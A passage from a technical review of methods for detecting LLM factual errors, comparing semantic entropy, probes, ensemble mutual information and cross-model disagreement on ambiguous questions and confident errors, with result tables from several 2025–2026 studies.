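Separating mutual information from entropy was supposed to prevent false alarms on questions with several valid answers, such as the first section's example of Google's two founders. This works only if each version has learned the whole range of answers, and instruction tuning seems to make that less likely. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models dropped to zero on most questions, even when several answers were valid. If each version settles on a single answer, the versions can easily disagree on a question with several valid answers, which would cause a false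 alarm.

Scores based on a single model have a more basic problem, which is that the distribution error can't be computed from the model's distribution p alone. For any p over K answers, the true distribution could be p itself, which makes the error zero. It could also put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p, which makes the error at least ln K. Any function of p has the same value in both cases.

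### Two datasets with estimated answer distributions

Measuring distribution error requires knowing the true distribution. Tomov and colleagues estimated it from English Wikipedia by counting how often each valid answer appears with keywords from the question, and they used an entailment model to check that the passages state the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

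The tests used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion weights, each with and without instruction tuning. The ensemble consists of these three models. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a question with a higher distribution error above one with a lower error, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all the models tested.

| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA | AmbigQA |
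|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information performs well on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. The probes' performance drops less, partly because it starts lower. On the most ambiguous questions, lower uncertainty goes with larger error for many scores. The right prediction for these questions spreads probability over many answers, so a model with low entropy is far from it.

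The problem is worse in larger models. Semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model to 0.91 with the 12-billion-weight one, but its score on MAQA fell from 0.69 to 0.55. Small models have often learned none of the valid answers and guess, so their high entropy still indicates ignorance, whereas high entropy in a larger model can simply mean that it has learned several valid answers.

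The true distributions are open to doubt because nobody has shown that a model would reproduce Wikipedia's frequencies, even with unlimited training. However, estimates from two other text collections gave similar results.

The choice of target, distribution error or false answers, matters more for confabulation. A model that gave "oxygen" a probability of 0.98 and heat and fuel 0.01 each would never give a false answer, but its distribution error under the Wikipedia counts would be 2.2 nats. A model that gave each of the three components 0.30 and a false answer 0.10 would be wrong one time in ten, but its distribution error would be only 0.11 nats. A score could therefore rank distribution errors no better than chance and still help find false answers.

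### How much worse does the detection of false answers get?

A more direct test counts an answer as correct if it matches any valid one. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, rewrote questions from MAQA into 539 sets of three. The first question in each set has a single answer. The second has several valid answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail a reader would need, and a model gets it right only by asking for clarification.

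The study tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. It scored them by prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as the most uncertain ones are withheld. A perfect ranking of answers by uncertainty scores 1, and a random one scores 0.

| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer, plus vague questions | All three kinds |
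|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers, but all still beat chance. Semantic density, which combines the answers' meanings with their probabilities, was the best method on single-answer questions but not on these. Performance dropped most for confidence stated by the model. Goloburda and colleagues report that vague questions and several valid answers cause opposite kinds of failure. A plausible reason is that several valid answers make a model look uncertain when it is right, while a vague question lets it pick one reading and answer confidently. The study covers neither ensembles nor probes, so it is unknown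 whether the performance of mutual information drops as much as that of semantic entropy.

### Predicting which questions are ambiguous

If uncertainty scores are reliable only on unambiguous questions, a detector could first estimate how ambiguous a question is. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train a classifier to do this. They also train two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones, and mix their outputs:

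error score = (1 − a) · E_unambiguous + a · E_ambiguous

Here a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. Suppose semantic entropy is high, and the first predictor gives a score of 0.8 and the second gives 0.4. If a is 0.7, the combined score is 0.52, so the high entropy has less effect on the score than it would on an unambiguous question. A second version of the method adjusts the error score in proportion to a.

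Information about ambiguity raised the PRR of some uncertainty scores by more than 0.10. It helped even on TriviaQA, which treats every question as having a single answer although roughly 16 percent are ambiguous. Some of the errors and false alarms in earlier tests on TriviaQA may therefore come from ambiguous questions.

The remedy is limited because ambiguity is hard to recognize. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. Activations from a middle layer reached 0.73 on AmbigQA but 0.56 on TriviaQA. Recognizing that a question is ambiguous also does not show whether the model knows any of its answers.

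### Confident errors about facts the model knows

The opposite problem occurs when models agree on a wrong answer. The guarantee for low entropy allows some confident errors, and two studies from 2025 examine puzzling cases where the model makes such errors on questions it can answer correctly.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, test whether a model knows an answer by showing it three worked examples and asking the question six times. One attempt always takes the most likely token, and the other five sample at a temperature of 0.5. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts match the reference exactly. They then ask the same question with different introductions. In one, a child wants help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students take a difficult test. If the model now answers wrongly, they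 count it as an error despite knowledge.

Certainty was measured by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. For each measure, the threshold was set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors despite knowledge were on the confident side.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extends the experiment to more ordinary prompts and shows that even a request for accuracy can trigger an error. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Depending on the model and the prompt, the models gave wrong answers to 4 to 6 percent of the TriviaQA questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and to 7 to 14 percent of such questions from Natural Questions, a set of real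 Google searches. Of the errors triggered by realistic prompts, 9 to 43 percent were confident.

These percentages are shares of the errors made despite knowledge, not of all errors. With the realistic prompts, errors despite knowledge affected at most 11 percent of the questions a model knew, so confident ones affected no more than about 5 percent. The percentages also depend on the threshold, and any imperfect measure of certainty will put some errors on the wrong side of it. There is better evidence that confident errors are more than noise, because they recur across prompts. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13 to 41 percent, compared with 4 to 14 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

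Six correct answers are good evidence of knowledge, since guesses at an open-ended question would rarely be right every time. Simhi and colleagues also checked the test by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it answers. The vector points from the average activations for wrong answers toward those for right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should mostly correct errors about facts the model already has. It corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7 percent of the errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both uncorrected.

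Probes handle confident errors better than measures of certainty do. In *HACK*, methods based on certainty rejected many errors overall but far fewer of the confident ones, whereas a linear probe did only slightly worse on those. Training the probe on more examples of confident errors improved it a little. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared three methods, and the one based on the diversity of sampled answers missed the most errors.

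### Confident errors without knowledge

Errors about facts a model knows are what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions. They are not confabulations, because they don't fill a gap in the model's knowledge. Simhi and colleagues deliberately leave confident errors caused by missing or false knowledge to later work. *HACK* categorizes such errors as "uninformed guess" but does not measure how common they are.

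Confident errors without knowledge were not measured, but they may well be more common than errors despite knowledge. On Natural Questions, the models failed all six attempts on 60 to 64 percent of the questions, while errors despite knowledge made up only about 2 to 5 percent of all questions. If even a small share of those failures were confident, the confident ones would outnumber the errors despite knowledge.

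Some evidence covers all kinds of confident error together. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at questions for which all the sampled answers meant the same thing. In some datasets, nearly half of these answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5.

Ma and colleagues' score uses logits instead of probabilities, averaging the negative logits of the chosen tokens over all answers with the same meaning. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax removes any information in the overall level of the logits. If a model's logits tend to be higher on familiar material, that level could reveal missing knowledge. On the unanimous questions, the score reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 with Qwen3 8B and a larger model, ERNIE. A single model's logits can therefore carry some evidence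 of an error that the model repeats in every answer. Ma and colleagues compared the score only with semantic entropy, so ordinary token probabilities might have worked as well.

### Which stable errors could sampled weights expose?

Sampling the weights can expose an error that repeatedly sampling answers from one model misses, but only if other plausible weights lead to a different answer. Whether they do depends on why the model repeats the error. The table gives the expected result for four causes.

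| Cause of the repeated error | Versions near the trained weights | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact, and each training run settles on its own invention | Disagree only if small changes in the weights alter the invention | Disagree |
| Missing fact, and the training text suggests an obvious guess | Agree | Mostly agree |
| Misconception common in the training text | Agree | Mostly agree |
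| Known fact, but the prompt triggers a wrong answer | Disagree if the error is fragile | Often disagree |

The Bayesian approach was designed for the first cause, as in the first section's example of confident disagreement. But a Laplace approximation or a set of adapters starts from a single trained model, so it may miss the answer that another training run would have produced.

The second cause is also confabulation, but no weight-space method would detect it. Many models might output "Paris" when asked for the birthplace of an obscure French painter. This guess reflects a real pattern in the data, and all plausible settings of the weights could produce it, leaving no disagreement to reveal the error.

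*HACK* provides some direct evidence for the fourth cause. It compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. For Mistral, Llama and Gemma, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. A second model would therefore expose many of these errors. *HACK* does not test whether a perturbed copy of the same model would do so.

### Disagreement between models from different developers

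In April 2026, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models can catch such errors. They used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their scores compare the meanings of answers through a similarity s:

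self-disagreement = 1 − average s between the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average s between its answers and those of the ensemble

The measure of epistemic uncertainty is total disagreement minus self-disagreement. If a model always gives the same date, its self-disagreement is zero. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.6 to those of the ensemble, total disagreement is 0.4, and all of it comes from differences between models.

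To test whether epistemic uncertainty catches confident errors, one study pooled ten datasets and selected the 5 percent of answers with the lowest self-disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for the wrong answers in this group than for the right ones. It separated wrong answers from right ones less well as self-disagreement rose.

They also compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, so that both scores used the same amount of text. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models.

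| Dataset | Self-disagreement | Difference between models alone | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

Total disagreement is the best detector on every dataset in the table. The difference between models is a poor detector on its own for closed-book trivia, partly because it subtracts self-disagreement and so misses the errors that repeated sampling finds. It is useful when added to self-disagreement. The gain on TruthfulQA is small, which fits the expectation that models often share misconceptions, though Hamidieh and colleagues attribute it to the many valid ways of answering those questions.

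More samples from one model did not make up the difference. On TriviaQA, total disagreement with one answer from each of the five models beat self-disagreement with 20 answers from one model by 0.08 to 0.16 AUROC. In the main comparison on the same dataset, the advantage was only 0.02 to 0.09, so its exact size is uncertain. Total disagreement also helped with larger models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

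The most relevant result for weight-space methods comes from an appendix experiment that replaces other developers' models with noisy copies of the model itself. The noise perturbs all but the strongest directions of each weight matrix. These copies sometimes improved on self-disagreement, but the overall gain was smaller than with different models. As with Noise Injection, the perturbed weights are not samples from a posterior, so a better choice of noise might give a larger gain.

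A second model may also help because it knows the answer, which has little to do with uncertainty. If one model invents a birthday and another learned the right one, their disagreement works as a fact check. Consistent with this, larger and more capable partners brought bigger improvements on TriviaQA, although a partner less than half the size of the tested model still helped. Disagreement was most informative on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right. On datasets where they got different questions right, the other models were often wrong when one was correct, which caused false alarms. Questions with several valid answers also caused false alarms.

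### Errors that different models share

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) audited 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. The participants asked each question 50 times. One of the two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options.

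| Model | Wrong overall | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The first and last rows come from the same comparison, in which the models answered without written reasoning. For GPT-4.1, high agreement lowered the error rate only from 52 to 48 percent. Ding calls it the frontier model, but in 2026 it was far behind the best models, and the study did not test models trained to reason. The result still shows a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On 28 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1 was also confidently wrong for every participant who asked them, whatever prompt they wrote.

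Some of that consistency comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every ordering on only 56 percent of the questions, and the smaller model's on 35 percent. A model that prefers certain positions can therefore look confident. Shuffling the options exposes such errors without changing the weights.

A smaller test compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions.

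| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. If GPT-4.1 got about 24 of the 46 questions wrong, in line with its overall error rate, then disagreement with Haiku, a model from a second provider, would flag about 14 of those errors and miss the other 10, so agreement between the two models would not prove that an answer is right.

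The test probably exaggerates how often models share a made-up answer, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers, whereas an invented birthday could be any of hundreds of dates. On AIME, the competition mathematics benchmark in the same audit, answers are integers from 0 to 999, and the models' wrong answers often differed from one another. The answer key may also be wrong for some GPQA questions. There were six questions that all four models got wrong, and on one of these they all chose D where the key lists B.

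These findings are consistent with the small overlap in *HACK*, which considered only questions that both models could answer. When a model gets a fact it knows wrong, the error seems to be specific to that model. Shared guesses, shared misconceptions and errors in the answer key are more likely on hard questions that several models cannot answer.

### Why different models are not samples from one posterior

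A posterior over weights, p(w | D), describes one network architecture with one prior and one set of training data. Llama, Gemma and Qwen have different numbers of weights, and their developers trained them on different text and fine-tuned them in different ways, so no single posterior contains all three. The success of cross-model disagreement therefore should not be treated as support for Bayesian methods, although Tomov and colleagues describe their three models as approximate posterior samples and Hamidieh and colleagues treat theirs as draws from a distribution over plausible models.

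One could instead define a posterior over whole models, weighting each by how well it predicts a common body of text, but this would not justify equal weights either. If one model's loss is 0.001 nats per token lower than the others', its log-likelihood over a trillion tokens is a billion nats higher. Unless the prior strongly favored the others, that model would get practically all the posterior probability, and the disagreement would disappear.

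Hamidieh and colleagues also assume that the average over their distribution of models equals the true distribution of answers. If that held, the models could share no errors. The questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude both get wrong are hard to reconcile with this assumption. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data will disagree too little.

Disagreement between two developers' models and disagreement within one model's posterior can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answer. Suppose one developer's training text mentions a birthday thousands of times and another's never does. The first model's posterior would be concentrated on the right date, so a weight-space method would correctly not flag its answer. The second model might invent a date, and comparing the two models would then cast doubt on the first model's correct answer.

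If one model has learned a fact that a second model's training data do not contain, comparing their answers exposes the second model's invention. This holds whether or not the second model's own posterior shows that it lacks the fact. Cross-model disagreement can therefore catch errors that even an exact posterior over the second model's weights would miss, so its successes do not show that approximating that posterior would work as well.
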